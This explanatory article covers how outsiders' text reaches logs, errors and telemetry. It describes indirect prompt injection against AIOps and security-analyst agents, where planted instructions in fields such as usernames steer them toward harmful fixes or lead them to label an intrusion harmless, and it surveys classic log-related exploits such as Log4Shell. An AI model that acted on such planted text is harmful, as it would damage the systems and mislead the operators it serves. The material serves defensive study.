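# How logs, error messages and telemetry can be used to attack AI agents

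## What diagnostic data is and how outsiders' text gets into it

Diagnostic data is the logs, error messages, crash reports, metrics, traces and test output that software produces so that someone can find out what went wrong. For most of computing history, only people and fairly simple programs read it, but now AI agents do too. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next action. Companies use agents to find out why a website is failing, sort security alerts and fix bugs, and much of that work starts with logs and error messages.

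Some of the text in those records comes from strangers. An attacker gets text of their choosing into a record, relying on the agent to read it later and act on it. The attacker does not need to break into the log. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues point out in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* that an outsider ordinarily cannot change how a system generates its records or edit old ones. The outsider can only act on the public side of the system, for example by visiting a page, which the system then records automatically.

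### The kinds of record and their readers

A log is the simplest kind of diagnostic data. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a record of the events that occur within an organisation's computing assets. Each entry in a log describes one event, such as a service starting, a user signing in or a disk filling up. An error message is the text a program produces when an operation fails. The user may see it on the screen, and the same text, or a longer version, often goes into the log. When a program crashes, it or the operating system may produce a crash report, which typically lists the functions that were running at that moment. Test output is what a developer gets back after running a program's automated checks.

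The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source monitoring project, defines metrics as numbers aggregated over a period of time, such as an error rate or processor load. A trace follows a single request through an application's services, for example from a gateway to a backend service to a database. Logs, metrics and traces that a running system emits automatically are together called telemetry. Monitoring products collect telemetry, store it in searchable form and raise alerts, for example when the number of requests for missing pages passes a threshold within a few minutes.

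Outsiders can get text into some kinds of diagnostic data more easily than others. A metric is a number, so an outsider can raise it by causing many errors but cannot normally insert text. Logs and traces do hold text. OpenTelemetry's sample of the details attached to one step of a trace includes the status code, which the server sets, along with the query in the web address and the text identifying the browser, both of which come from the visitor.

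The people who read logs are mostly system and network administrators, security staff, incident response teams and developers. Scarfone and Souppaya list tuning performance, recording users' actions and investigating malicious activity among the uses of logs. Investigators often open a log because something unexpected has happened, and the entries about unexpected events tend to be the ones that contain outsiders' input.

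### Why error records quote the input

*CWE-117*, an entry in the catalogue of software weaknesses kept by the US non-profit MITRE, gives an example of how submitted text gets into a log. A program expects a number, but someone submits "twenty-one". The program logs that it failed to parse the value and quotes it. Without the quoted text, a developer would know that something had gone wrong but have little idea what to fix.

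Official and commercial guidance encourages quoting input in logs. The UK Department for Education asks that a log entry identify the user who performed the action and, if known, the reason for any failure. Datadog sells monitoring software, and its *Best Practices for Monitoring Authentication Logs* recommends recording the attempted username even when no such account exists, because repeated failures under particular names can help to detect an attack. An organisation that stopped quoting input would therefore be less able to notice intruders.

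How much of this text gets into the diagnostic data depends on the application. Acting as outsiders, Pasquini and colleagues sent 120 automated requests to a test social-network application and then found 29 records containing text they had chosen. They could count these records only because they had access to the application's telemetry. A real attacker would not know which requests had put text into the records.

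### One failed login

Suppose a visitor enters a username and password on a company's login page. The browser sends both to the company's server, along with details it attaches to every request, such as the user agent, a line of text naming the browser and operating system. The server finds no match for the username, refuses the login and writes an entry in its log. On a larger site, another program copies the entry to a central store, where it stays among millions of others until a person or program searches for it.

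OWASP's *Application Logging Vocabulary Cheat Sheet*, from a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, proposes a standard layout for such entries. These are its main fields, with the party that decides the content of each:

| Field | Content after a failed login | Who decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The moment of the event | The system |
| Application and host name | The program and machine that handled the request | The system |
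| Level | The severity, here a warning | The system |
| Event | A fixed term for a failed login, then the attempted username | The system chooses the term, the outsider the name |
| Description | A short stock sentence with the username inside it | The system chooses the sentence, the outsider the name |
| User agent | The browser's description of itself | The outsider |
| Source address | The network address behind the request | The outsider, within narrow limits |

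The layout omits the password but includes the username twice. The visitor's software can send any text as the user agent, even though that field looks like a technical detail established by the system. Pasquini and colleagues distinguish fields that an outsider controls fully from fields that an outsider can influence only within a fixed set of possible values, and they put network addresses, such as the source address here, in the second group. An attacker may be able to choose which address to connect from, but cannot put arbitrary text in that field.

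An outsider-controlled field is a part of a diagnostic record whose content is chosen by someone outside the organisation. A username field can be one even when a site restricts which usernames it accepts. OpenSSF's *pyscg-0022*, a secure-coding guideline for Python, allows only unaccented letters, digits and three punctuation marks, up to 64 characters. The code it recommends still logs rejected input, altering the line breaks to keep the entry on one line but leaving the words unchanged. This helps investigators see what a visitor tried, but it also lets a visitor put a readable sentence into the log by typing it in place of a username.

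### A person, a program and an agent read the same line

The log-review checklist by Chuvakin and Zeltser (2010), which Zeltser revised in 2026, lists phrases for reviewers to look for in Linux logs, such as "Failed password" and "Invalid user". An experienced reviewer assumes that a stranger typed the name in an entry containing one of these phrases, and would probably find it odd if the name turned out to be advice on how to repair the server.

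A conventional monitoring program matches fixed terms without interpreting the text. OWASP designed its logging vocabulary to support this. For example, a program can count the failed logins for one account and lock the account when they reach a limit. It only compares the username with other strings, so it treats a sentence in that field as another username that does not exist.

The exception is an interpreter, a program that by design or through a flaw carries out the text it reads instead of only storing or displaying it. A command line is an interpreter, and so is a web browser when a page contains a script. If the text comes from an attacker, the result can be code execution, which means that the attacker's instructions run on someone else's machine.

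An agent reads the entry as language. The model also receives the field names and quotation marks, and a capable model may well infer from them that the username came from outside, but it has to do so each time. Unlike a counting program, a model can follow an instruction in the username field, because language models have no firm boundary between text to examine and instructions to follow. When an agent does follow one, it fits the definition of an interpreter, even though nobody meant it to interpret usernames.

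### How the text reaches an agent

Anthropic's 2025 article *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLMs are large language models. A tool is a function that the software around the model runs at the model's request, such as a log search or a command on a server. The software adds the tool's output, which is whatever the function returns, to the model's context. The context is the text from which the model produces its next step, and it already holds the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. A record of a failed login reaches the agent this way, as a few dozen words in the output of a log search.

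Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data sources. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and since December 2025 it has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, count more than 5 billion downloads of its developer kits, over 4.5 billion of them in the latest year. The number of users is far smaller, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Once the maker of a log store or an error tracker offers an MCP connection, a customer can attach a compatible agent to it without writing special software. The agent can then read what strangers have caused the system to record.

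Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a model will later read as data. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, stresses that a third party mounts the attack, not the model's user, and that the user is often the one harmed. The attacker may make an agent carry out a malicious task instead of the user's task or alongside it. A planted instruction is text that an attacker has put into diagnostic data for this purpose. It doesn't have to look like a command, because a false explanation of a fault can also steer an agent.

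Pasquini and colleagues observe that research on indirect prompt injection generally assumes an attacker who fully controls some web page or document that the model reads. In a log, the attacker controls only the fragments that the system happens to quote, and the agent may never look at them. The agent's task, however, helps the attacker. An agent investigating a fault is looking for a cause and a repair, and can often carry out the repair itself, whereas a model that summarises web pages has no particular reason to change a server's configuration.

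### Agents that repair systems and models that read security logs

AIOps, or AI for IT operations, is the use of AI to detect, diagnose and repair faults in running computer systems. An AIOps agent usually starts work when an alert arrives. The alert may come from a fixed rule, from software that looks for unusual patterns, or from a person who files a ticket or writes in a chat channel; some agents run on a schedule instead. The agent then gathers telemetry over several rounds, using each result to choose the next query. In one test run that Pasquini and colleagues describe, the agent fetched the metrics of the social-network application and looked at network errors, dropped packets and memory use. At the fifth of six steps it read the web server's logs, which contained the outsiders' text, and it finished with the traces.

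The agent uses this material to decide on a root cause and propose a remedy, such as changing a setting or installing a different version of a program. If a human is in the loop, the agent hands its diagnosis to an engineer, who decides whether to apply the remedy. If the system is fully autonomous, the agent or a second agent applies it directly through a command line. Pasquini and colleagues treat both setups as open to attack, since even an engineer may approve a remedy if the diagnosis is plausible and the repair is of a familiar kind.

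A security analyst model is a language model with the narrower job of classifying, summarising or advising on security logs. It might judge whether a night's failed logins came from an attack or from an employee who forgot a password, and write a short account for the staff on duty. Even if the model has no tools for changing anything, a planted instruction can do harm by making it label an intrusion as harmless. People who rely on the summary may then never open the log entries themselves.

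### Forging entries, executing them, and leaking through a logging tool

People have worried about hostile text in logs for decades, mostly under the name of log forging. MITRE uses the term for attacks that add entries to a log or change how a program parses an entry. The usual cause is software that copies input into the log without neutralising the characters that separate entries, so one submission looks like two events. A forger may want to cover tracks, skew statistics or implicate somebody else. OpenSSF warns that a forger can make failed logins look successful in an audit log. These attacks work by misleading whoever reads the log, without running any code.

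If a component executes text from a log, an attack can succeed whatever the investigator believes. MITRE includes this danger under the same weakness, describing an attacker who puts commands in the log and exploits a vulnerability in the utility that processes it. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) gives the example of a script in a log file that runs when an administrator views the file in a web browser, letting the attacker gain access as the administrator. The vulnerable component can even be the logging software itself, as in Log4Shell, the 2021 vulnerability in a widely used Java library.

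The word "logging" also appears in a different kind of attack. In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) used a malicious tool description to make agents call an attacker's logging tool, which received the user's request and the agent's answer.

A planted instruction resembles both forgery and execution. It misleads a reader about the state of the system, and a reader that has tools may act on the mistake by running commands on a machine, without anyone else being deceived. The entry that carries the instruction doesn't have to be forged. Every field in the failed login can be accurate, because someone did try to sign in under that "name" at that time, and the server did refuse. Accordingly, Pasquini and colleagues report that their attack is not stopped by strict log formatting or the usual input sanitization, which developers adopted to prevent forged entries.

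## Vulnerability reports: programs that executed text while recording it

Storing a line of text in a log should not require a program to carry out anything the line contains. Some widely used programs have done so anyway, and others have let the text damage their own memory in a way that gave the sender control. Public vulnerability reports describe these flaws in detail, often including when a flaw entered the code and what the repair changed. In each case the program had some power that it did not need for logging. (Other flaws take effect only later, when somebody opens or reprocesses a log.)

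Most of these reports have an identifier from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public numbering system that MITRE runs. The US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST maintains, adds a description and usually a severity score out of 10.

### Outsiders' text as a template: rpc.statd

C programs usually compose log entries from a template, called a format string. A template might consist of the words "Login failed for user" and a placeholder, and the program supplies the username separately. The function that builds the entry copies the words and replaces the placeholder with the username. A placeholder is therefore an instruction to the function. Most kinds make it fetch a value from memory and display it, and one kind makes it write a number into memory.

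A format-string flaw arises when a programmer passes an outsider's text to this function as the template itself. The mistake can easily survive testing because ordinary names contain no placeholders and come out unchanged. If the text does contain placeholders, the function follows them even though the program has supplied no values for them. It then reads whatever comes next in memory, or writes to memory it should not change. An attacker who controls what it writes, and where, can redirect the program to code they choose.

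The Linux service rpc.statd, which supports file sharing between machines, had this flaw. Several popular Linux distributions included it, often installed by default. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2000-0666* (2000), a copy of the National Vulnerability Database entry, gives a publication date of 16 July 2000 and says remote attackers could gain root privileges, meaning full control of the machine. Intruders were already exploiting the flaw by 18 August, according to an advisory issued that day by CERT/CC (2000), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to vulnerabilities. The Ramen worm, which copied itself from one Linux machine to another, later used the same flaw.

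According to CERT/CC, rpc.statd passed text from its users to syslog, the system's standard logging function, as the format string. CERT/CC's *rpc.statd vulnerable to remote root compromise via format string stack overwrite* (2000) reproduces a log entry from a compromised machine, a warning about a suspicious character in a hostname sent by another computer. The service's check had apparently caught the bad hostname, but the attack succeeded when the service logged the warning.

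The rpc.statd program only needed to copy the hostname, but it also followed placeholders inside it. A programmer can prevent this by using a constant template and supplying the hostname as a value. The program then copies any placeholders as ordinary characters, so it doesn't need to check the hostname for anything dangerous. The developers of NetBSD, a related operating system, told CERT/CC that their version did not appear to be affected because it already used constant templates in every call to syslog. CERT/CC also suggested blocking the service at the firewall, but said that this would keep outside intruders away without repairing the flaw.

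### The same mistake in an iPhone's Wi-Fi service

On 18 June 2021 Carl Schou, a reverse engineer, reported that an iPhone had lost its Wi-Fi after joining a network whose name contained placeholders. Neither restarting the phone nor renaming the network fixed it. Two days later codecolor.ist's *Quick Analysis for the SSID Format String Bug* (2021) reproduced the crash on a test device and identified a format-string bug, a type "rarely seen nowadays". Whoever sets up a hotspot chooses its name, so every phone that joins handles text an outsider controls.

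Apple fixed the flaw, CVE-2021-30800, in iOS 14.7, according to SecurityWeek's *Tens of Vulnerabilities Patched by Apple in macOS and iOS*. It affected versions 14.0 to 14.6, and owners could restore Wi-Fi by resetting the phone's network settings. The visible damage was only a crash, but *CVE-2021-30800* (2021), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, says that joining a malicious network could also lead to code execution. SecurityWeek also reported that Apple had quietly patched a code-execution flaw, also involving network names, earlier that year.

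Like rpc.statd, the phone had no need to interpret placeholders in a name. The INCIBE entry describes Apple's fix only as "improved checks", which could mean a constant template or a filter on network names. The entry also doesn't specify whether the phone was composing a log message or some other text when it crashed, so the case is better evidence that format-string flaws persisted for two decades than that logging caused this one.

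### Too much text for the logger's memory: systemd-journald

On many Linux machines, a service called systemd-journald collects log messages from other programs. The security company Qualys published three flaws in it on 9 January 2019. Qualys' *System Down* (2019) explains that CVE-2018-16864 and CVE-2018-16865 let a sender corrupt the service's memory, and that CVE-2018-16866 leaked some of that memory's contents.

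A running program keeps short-lived data in a limited region of memory called the stack. For each log entry, journald reserved stack space in proportion to something the sender controlled. In CVE-2018-16864 this was the length of the command that had started the sending program, which journald records as context. In CVE-2018-16865 it was the number of fields in the entry. A large enough entry could push the reserved space past the end of the stack into other memory, and data that journald then wrote there could change which code it ran next. The leak occurred because journald read past the end of a message and copied the neighbouring memory into the log.

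Qualys combined CVE-2018-16865 with the leak to gain full control of a machine, which took 10 minutes on average on 32-bit systems and 70 minutes on 64-bit ones. The attacker already had to be able to run programs on the machine, but Red Hat's *CVE-2018-16865* notes that a remote attacker could reach machines that use an add-on for passing log entries over a network. Qualys believed that every Linux distribution using systemd had the flaws, but found that recent versions of SUSE, openSUSE and Fedora were not exploitable because their makers had built the software with extra stack protection.

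The attack on journald depended on the size and structure of an entry, not on text being treated as instructions, as it was in rpc.statd. A logger that only copies text can therefore still end up running an attacker's code. The sender could decide how much of the logger's stack an entry would occupy, a power it did not need. Jędrzejewski-Szmek removed that power for the first flaw by changing *journald* to stop storing the command on the stack. For the second, Jędrzejewski-Szmek limited an entry to about a thousand fields and disputed the official description of the cause, attributing the problem to the many tiny fields, each of which took up far more memory than the few characters it contained.

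Debian, a Linux distribution, introduced a small bug when it adapted the repairs for its older version of systemd. The adapted code failed to release memory after use, as Bonaccorso (2019) reported in *systemd regression update*. Debian corrected this within days.

### Log4j's lookups and what they were for

Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228) was a flaw in Log4j, a free library that Java developers build into their programs to write logs. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first inquiry by a panel the US government set up to study major security incidents. The review cites 28.6 million downloads of Log4j between August and November 2021, and almost 7,000 open-source projects that depended on the library by mid-December.

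Log4j had a feature called message lookups. As the software company JFrog explains, the feature replaced certain special strings with text that the library generated during logging. A developer could use a lookup to add a detail such as the Java version to a log entry without writing code to retrieve it.

In July 2013 a member of the open-source community asked Log4j's maintainers to add a lookup based on the Java Naming and Directory Interface (JNDI), and supplied the code. JNDI lets a Java program request data or an object by name from a directory, which may be on another machine. The Board says the addition was meant to make data easier to store and retrieve. The maintainers reviewed the code, accepted it on 18 July, and included it in the general release of version 2.0 the following year.

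Lookups make sense in a configuration file, where the developer decides what each log entry should include. But Log4j also searched for them in log messages, which contain usernames, user agents and other text from outsiders.

### From a logged string to remote code

An attacker put a JNDI lookup into any field the application would log, such as the username in a failed login. Log4j evaluated the lookup while writing the log entry, which made the application contact a server the attacker had named. The server's response directed the application to Java code, which the application loaded and ran with its own privileges.

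Each step of the attack used a feature much as its designers had intended, and none required corrupting memory. This may be why nobody caught the combination for so long. Log4j's developers told the Board that automated security testing would not have found it, although an extensive audit might have. The Board concluded that a focused review in 2013 by someone who understood JNDI's security implications could have identified the problem, but the volunteers lacked the resources for one. Several researchers publicly described the dangers of JNDI and related Java features between 2015 and 2019, but their work did not lead anyone to report the flaw in Log4j.

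Good programming practice protected less against this flaw than against format-string flaws. According to Apache, an attacker needed to control only a log message or its parameters, the values a program supplies separately from the template. So a developer who used a constant template and passed the username as a value, as NetBSD did in rpc.statd, was still exposed. The National Vulnerability Database scored the flaw 10.0, the maximum, because an attack was simple and required neither an account on the system nor any action by a user.

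### Four releases in December 2021

An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw privately on 24 November 2021. Apache's developers worked on the fix in public and tagged a candidate release on 6 December. On 9 December a Chinese security company posted a redacted picture of a working attack on WeChat. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose that someone had worked out the flaw from the candidate release, but could not verify this. Apache published version 2.15.0 on 10 December, earlier than planned.

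Three more releases followed within the month. The dates here are those on which the Board records each flaw:

| Release | Flaw repaired | What the release took away | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | CVE-2021-44228, 10 December | Message lookups, by default; JNDI connections to other machines, by default | In some configurations, outsiders' text still reached a lookup |
| 2.16.0 | CVE-2021-45046, 14 December | Message lookups, entirely; all use of JNDI, by default | In some configurations, outsiders' text could crash the application |
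| 2.17.0 | CVE-2021-45105, 18 December | Repeated evaluation of lookups outside the configuration's own text; JNDI's use of LDAP, a protocol for querying directories on other machines | Someone able to edit the logging configuration could run remote code |
| 2.17.1 | CVE-2021-44832, 28 December | Remote sources in the feature that writes logs to a database | The configuration itself stayed powerful |

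The first release left the lookup code in place but restricted its use. Researchers soon found that in some configurations Log4j inserted outsiders' text by another route and still evaluated it. Apache first rated this second flaw 3.7, as a way to crash a program, then raised the score to 9.0 after researchers showed that it could leak information and run code. Researchers also found ways around the restriction on JNDI connections.

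The temporary measures had similar weaknesses. Apache had recommended settings that turned off message lookups, but withdrew the advice after discovering that some parts of Log4j still performed them. Deleting the JNDI component from an installed copy blocked the route to remote code, but other lookups could still crash the application or expose private data to people with access to the logs. Many organisations configured firewalls to reject requests that looked like attacks, but people on social media shared ways to evade the firewalls. The Board judged that these temporary measures helped in the short term but did not correct the underlying problem.

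Version 2.16.0 deleted message lookups altogether. Apache described the deletion as recommended hardening that was not required to fix the original flaw. Strictly speaking that was correct, since 2.15.0 had already turned the feature off by default, but deleting the code ensured that no overlooked route could reach it. Disabling JNDI probably inconvenienced few users. The Register's *Apache takes off, nukes insecure feature at the heart of Log4j* (2021) quoted release notes in which Apache called the large majority of users "unlikely to be using it".

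Log4j had been able to evaluate expressions in a message, contact other machines because of them, and load code from the replies, none of which is needed to record the message. The releases stopped it from evaluating expressions in messages, and disabled and then narrowed the other two abilities. Log4j kept lookups in its configuration files. Apache's *Security*, a page that sets out the library's assumptions about attackers, treats those files as trusted input that can execute arbitrary code, and no longer counts a flaw as a vulnerability if the attacker must first be able to edit them. It says that Log4j does not evaluate message parameters, and tells developers to keep format strings constant and never build them from users' input. These rules let developers give Log4j instructions through its configuration, but do not let outsiders do so through text that ends up in a message.

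### The Review Board's findings

The Cyber Safety Review Board's report of 11 July 2022, which drew on information from nearly 80 organisations and individuals, traced the earliest known use of the flaw to 1 December 2021. The company that observed this activity thought it was consistent with somebody testing the Alibaba engineer's demonstration, and the Board found no other evidence of attacks before the disclosure on 9 December. Five days later, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second to exploit the flaw.

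One US cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from the Log4j vulnerability. Much of the difficulty was in finding Log4j, because developers had embedded it in other components, which other developers had then built into finished products. Apache had no list of users to notify. Some organisations kept inventories of the components in their software, but none of the groups the Board consulted had used one to locate vulnerable copies.

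The known damage was smaller than many experts had predicted. Companies told the Board of ransomware incidents, intrusions by state-backed groups and attackers who used victims' machines to mine cryptocurrency, but the Board had not learned of any significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j. It was cautious about this finding because reporting was mostly voluntary and many organisations did not track whether attackers had exploited the flaw.

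The Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in systems for perhaps a decade or longer.

### Vulnerable copies four years later

Later figures fit that forecast. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* reports that developers downloaded Log4j nearly 300 million times in 2025 from Maven Central, the main public store of Java components. About 40 million of those downloads (about 13%) still contained Log4Shell. Among the large software-producing countries that Sonatype compared, the share ranged from 8% in Brazil and France to 29% in India.

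These figures don't show how many machines are vulnerable, because an automated system may download the same component every time it rebuilds a program, and a company can keep running a copy it downloaded years ago without appearing in them. Contrast Security, a company that monitors running applications, has measured software in use. It found in late 2024 that 12% of Java applications still used vulnerable versions of Log4j, according to ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* The sample presumably consists of applications that its customers monitor, which may be better or worse maintained than the rest. The two percentages are probably close by coincidence, given how different the measurements are, but both suggest that a sizeable minority of users had not moved to a repaired version after three or four years.

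The Log4j maintainers removed the dangerous feature within days of disclosure, but the attack still works against programs that use an old version in a vulnerable configuration.

### How far case reports can be trusted as evidence

A vulnerability report can establish that a mechanism is real. It usually names the affected versions, and other people can often check the claim by running the software, as codecolor.ist did with the iPhone. The reports together also make it hard to blame one careless programmer. The developers of rpc.statd and Log4j worked separately, in different languages and more than a decade apart, and both allowed outsiders' text into a place where the software would interpret it as instructions.

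The reports don't measure how common such flaws are, because they cover only flaws that somebody found and chose to publish, and nobody publishes a matching list of logging programs found to be sound. The numbers also depend heavily on where researchers are looking. Apache's list for Log4j 2 has one vulnerability from 2017, in which a program receiving log events over a network could run code hidden in them, one from 2020, and four from December 2021. The increase came from many more people examining the library after Log4Shell made it famous, not from a sudden decline in its quality.

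A lack of reports is also weak evidence that a program is safe. Log4j's message lookup flaw existed for eight years before anyone reported it to Apache, and as of early November 2021, none of Log4j's published vulnerabilities concerned message lookups. The older of journald's memory flaws entered the code in December 2011, about seven years before Qualys found it.

Attacks are even harder to count. After Log4Shell was disclosed, researchers scanned the internet for vulnerable systems, and many organisations could not tell the researchers' traffic from attackers'. Akamai, a large content delivery network company, attributed about 57% of the exploitation activity it saw in the first week to known malicious actors. Another company told the Board that security firms and researchers accounted for a high volume of the early attempts. The Board could find no authoritative source on how often attackers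 had succeeded, even though thousands of security professionals had worked on the flaw.

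## Vulnerability reports: programs that executed text when a record was read

Log4Shell caused harm while an application was writing a log entry. In other cases, the record was harmless until someone opened it with a program that treated part of it as instructions. An AI agent is like that program because it had no part in recording the text, and any harm starts when it reads it.

The victim also depends on which program executes the text. Log4Shell gave an attacker the privileges of the application that logged the text. If the program used to read the log executes the text instead, the attacker gets the privileges of the person using it, who is often an administrator working on a different machine from the one the attacker contacted.

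### Control sequences in a terminal window

Administrators often read logs in a terminal emulator, a program that imitates the text-only screens of older computers. Other programs send it characters to display, and can also send escape sequences, which start with a non-printing character and make the terminal perform actions such as changing the text colour or moving the cursor.

Developers later added more powerful sequences. In Digital Defense's *Terminal Emulator Security Issues* (2003), the security researcher H D Moore tested nine terminal emulators and found that two, Eterm and rxvt, would save the window's contents to a file when they received a certain sequence. Anyone who could get text onto the screen could therefore create a file on the administrator's computer. A more common feature let a program request the window's title, which the terminal then placed on the command line as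 if the user had typed it. An attacker could set the title to a command, but the user still had to press Enter to run it. Moore pointed out that these were all documented features, and that people had known about hostile terminal input for more than ten years.

Logs gave outsiders a way to get text onto an administrator's screen. The Apache web server kept escape characters out of its access log but not its error log, and a visitor could put them there by requesting a file with those characters in its name. In an invented story in Moore's paper, an administrator keeps the error log scrolling in an Eterm window. An intruder who has failed to find a flaw in the web server itself requests a file whose name is an escape sequence. The server logs the name, Eterm carries out the sequence, and the intruder takes over the administrator's workstation.

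Apache rated the error-log flaw, CVE-2003-0020, low severity because it only made it easier to attack terminals that had flaws of their own. Apache received the report on 24 February 2003 and released fixed versions in March and May 2004. Red Hat had already patched the copies it distributed to keep control characters out of the error log. The developer of the Eterm terminal replied to Moore within a day. Jennings (2003), in *Re: Terminal Emulator Security Issues*, proposed stripping all control characters from window titles.

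Two decades later, David Leadbeater did a new audit of terminal emulators and published the results on dgl.cx. Nearly all terminals had turned off title reporting by default, but several had not, and Moore's example from 2003 worked unchanged on one of them. The audit led to ten CVE entries for terminal flaws that could allow code execution. Leadbeater also found widely used tools that still printed outsiders' text without escaping it (replacing special characters with harmless equivalents). Python's built-in web server was one of these tools. Developers often run it in a terminal and watch its log, much like the administrator in Moore's story.

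### The same flaw in Apache Tomcat in 2025

Apache Tomcat, a server for web applications written in Java, had a similar flaw until 2025. According to the project's advisory, *CVE-2025-55754* (Thomas, 2025), Tomcat did not escape these sequences in its log messages. If Tomcat was running in a Windows console that supported them, an attacker could use a specially made web address to manipulate the console and the clipboard, then try to trick an administrator into running a command. Apache found no way to mount the attack on other operating systems but did not rule it out.

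Apache again rated the flaw as low. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave it 9.6 out of 10, which counts as critical, in a score attached to MITRE's *Apache Tomcat* (2025). CISA took into account that a user has to act, but assumed severe damage once that happens. Apache presumably gave more weight to the conditions the attack needs: the right operating system, a console window that someone is watching, and an administrator who falls for the trick. Both ratings are defensible, and the gap between them comes more from how the flaw was scored than from any disagreement over how it works.

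### Scripts in pages that display diagnostic data

Many organisations read logs in a web browser instead of a terminal. If a log viewer copies a username into its page without escaping it, a script in the username may run in the reader's browser with that person's access to the website. The SEI gives the example of an administrator who opens a log file in a browser.

Apache's list of vulnerabilities in its web server includes flaws of this type, though they were in pages the server generates on demand, not in viewers for stored logs. One flaw, in the default error page, let a remote attacker run a script in another visitor's browser. Apache fixed it in October 2002, less than two weeks after receiving the report. Another was in the status page, which shows the server's current activity. Apache released a fix in September 2007, received a report of another script flaw in the same page that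 December, and fixed that one in January 2008.

The status page was off by default, and both of its flaws mattered only on sites that had made it public. This makes these cases weaker evidence about log viewers than the terminal cases are about terminals. But they show that the developers of a heavily used server twice overlooked the problem in a page meant for diagnosis.

### Spreadsheet formulas in exported logs

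An investigator who wants to sort or count log entries may export them to a CSV file, a plain-text table with commas between the cells. The format has no way to mark a cell as text or as a formula, so a spreadsheet program such as Excel treats a cell as a formula if it begins with certain characters. Some formulas can start other programs.

CloudTrail records users' actions in an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. Rhino Security Labs' *Cloud Security Risks (P2)* describes an attack through CloudTrail that the company disclosed in February 2018. A user tries to create a new log, called a trail, with a formula as its name. AWS rejects the name as invalid but records the failed attempt, including the name. The entry appears about eight minutes later and can be exported for 90 days. If a colleague exports the history and opens it in Excel, Excel treats the name as a formula and, once the colleague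 accepts two warnings, starts a program on the colleague's computer.

The attacker needed permission to create trails, but could have used a stolen password to get it. That permission gave the attacker no rights over anyone else's computer, and those rights came from whoever opened the file.

Rhino Security Labs had described a similar flaw in Microsoft's cloud service a week earlier, in *Cloud Security Risks (Part 1)*, and some readers had objected that the warnings would make a user suspicious enough to cancel. The company answered that the two warnings tell users to continue only if they trust the source of the file, and that this file came from the victim's own AWS account. That is a good point about the wording, but the company did not measure how many people would click through the warnings, and it cited unnamed earlier research for its claim that most do.

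AWS responded by documenting the risk for its users. The problem extended beyond cloud providers. Deloitte's *UiPath “Orchestrator”* reports that users of a monitoring platform for office automation could set their username to a formula, which would reach anyone who exported the data and opened it in a spreadsheet.

### A log file loaded as program code: Laravel Ignition

Laravel is a framework for building websites in the programming language PHP, and a package called Ignition produced its default error pages. Ignition also offered repairs. If a page failed because of an undefined variable, for example, the developer could click a button to have Ignition edit the file. The feature was for developers, but some public websites ran in debug mode, which let any visitor use it.

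In November 2020 a security team found one such website during an audit for a client. *Laravel <= v8.4.2 debug mode* (Fol, 2021) explains that a visitor could request a repair directly and choose which file Ignition opened. If the file did not exist, Laravel logged an error that quoted the requested name. With further requests, the visitor could make Ignition convert the log into a format from which PHP runs code, and then open the log. The attacker's code ran with the privileges of the web application. According to GCVE, the attacker did not need an account.

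The text in the log was harmless until Ignition opened the file as something other than a log. The attacker could trigger both the writing and the reading, so there was no need to wait for an administrator to read it, unlike in the terminal and spreadsheet cases.

The method was awkward. The attacker's text made up only a small part of the log and appeared twice in each entry, between a date and a long list of functions. Fol's team got it to work on their own machine, but it failed on the client's website because the log file there had a different name, which they spent hours trying to guess. They eventually ran code by using the same flaw in Ignition in a way that didn't involve the log.

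Ignition's maintainers fixed the repair feature that read the log and left the log unchanged, so Laravel could still quote failed requests in it. According to the release note quoted in *Bump facade/ignition from 2.5.1 to 2.5.2*, the feature would from then on open only template files and refuse the special kind of address that the attack depended on.

Attackers have used the flaw heavily. CIRCL's *CVE-2021-3129 (GCVE-0-2021-3129)*, a database entry from Luxembourg's incident response centre, shows that CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in September 2023 and knew of its use in ransomware campaigns. A European entry in the same database still listed it as exploited in November 2026. Neither entry gives the route the attackers took, so it is unclear how many of these attacks involved a log.

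### A crash report evaluated as code: Ubuntu's Apport

Apport is the crash reporter for Ubuntu, a Linux distribution. It writes a file when a program crashes and can open such a file later to help the user report the problem. The file's CrashDB field identifies the database that should receive the report. Ubuntu's *CVE-2016-9949* (2016) explains that if this field began with a certain character, Apport evaluated it as Python code.

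If an attacker wrote a crash file and persuaded someone to open it, the code in the field would run with that user's privileges. The attacker controlled the whole record instead of a few fragments, and did not need a program to crash.

In *Arbitrary code execution through crafted CrashDB or Package/Source fields in .crash files*, O'Cearbhaill reported the flaw and traced it to a change made in August 2012. Apport opened crash files by default, so a victim only had to click on one. O'Cearbhaill suggested reading the field as JSON, which has text, numbers and lists but no commands. Ubuntu released a fix in December 2016.

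The same report covered another flaw, in how Apport used the package name in a crash file to find scripts written for that package. Apport did not check the name properly, so a crafted name could point it to a script elsewhere on the computer, such as in the user's downloads folder, and Apport would run it.

### Should the recorder clean the text, or should the viewer handle it safely?

The fixes went to different places:

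| Case | Who wrote the text | What acted on it | With whose privileges | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache error log, 2003 | Any visitor to the website | The administrator's terminal | The administrator's, on their own workstation | Apache filtered the log; most terminals disabled the riskiest features |
| Apache status page, 2007 and 2008 | A remote attacker | The viewer's browser | The viewer's, on that website | Apache repaired the page |
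| Apport, 2016 | Whoever made the crash file | Apport | Those of the user who opened the file | Ubuntu repaired Apport |
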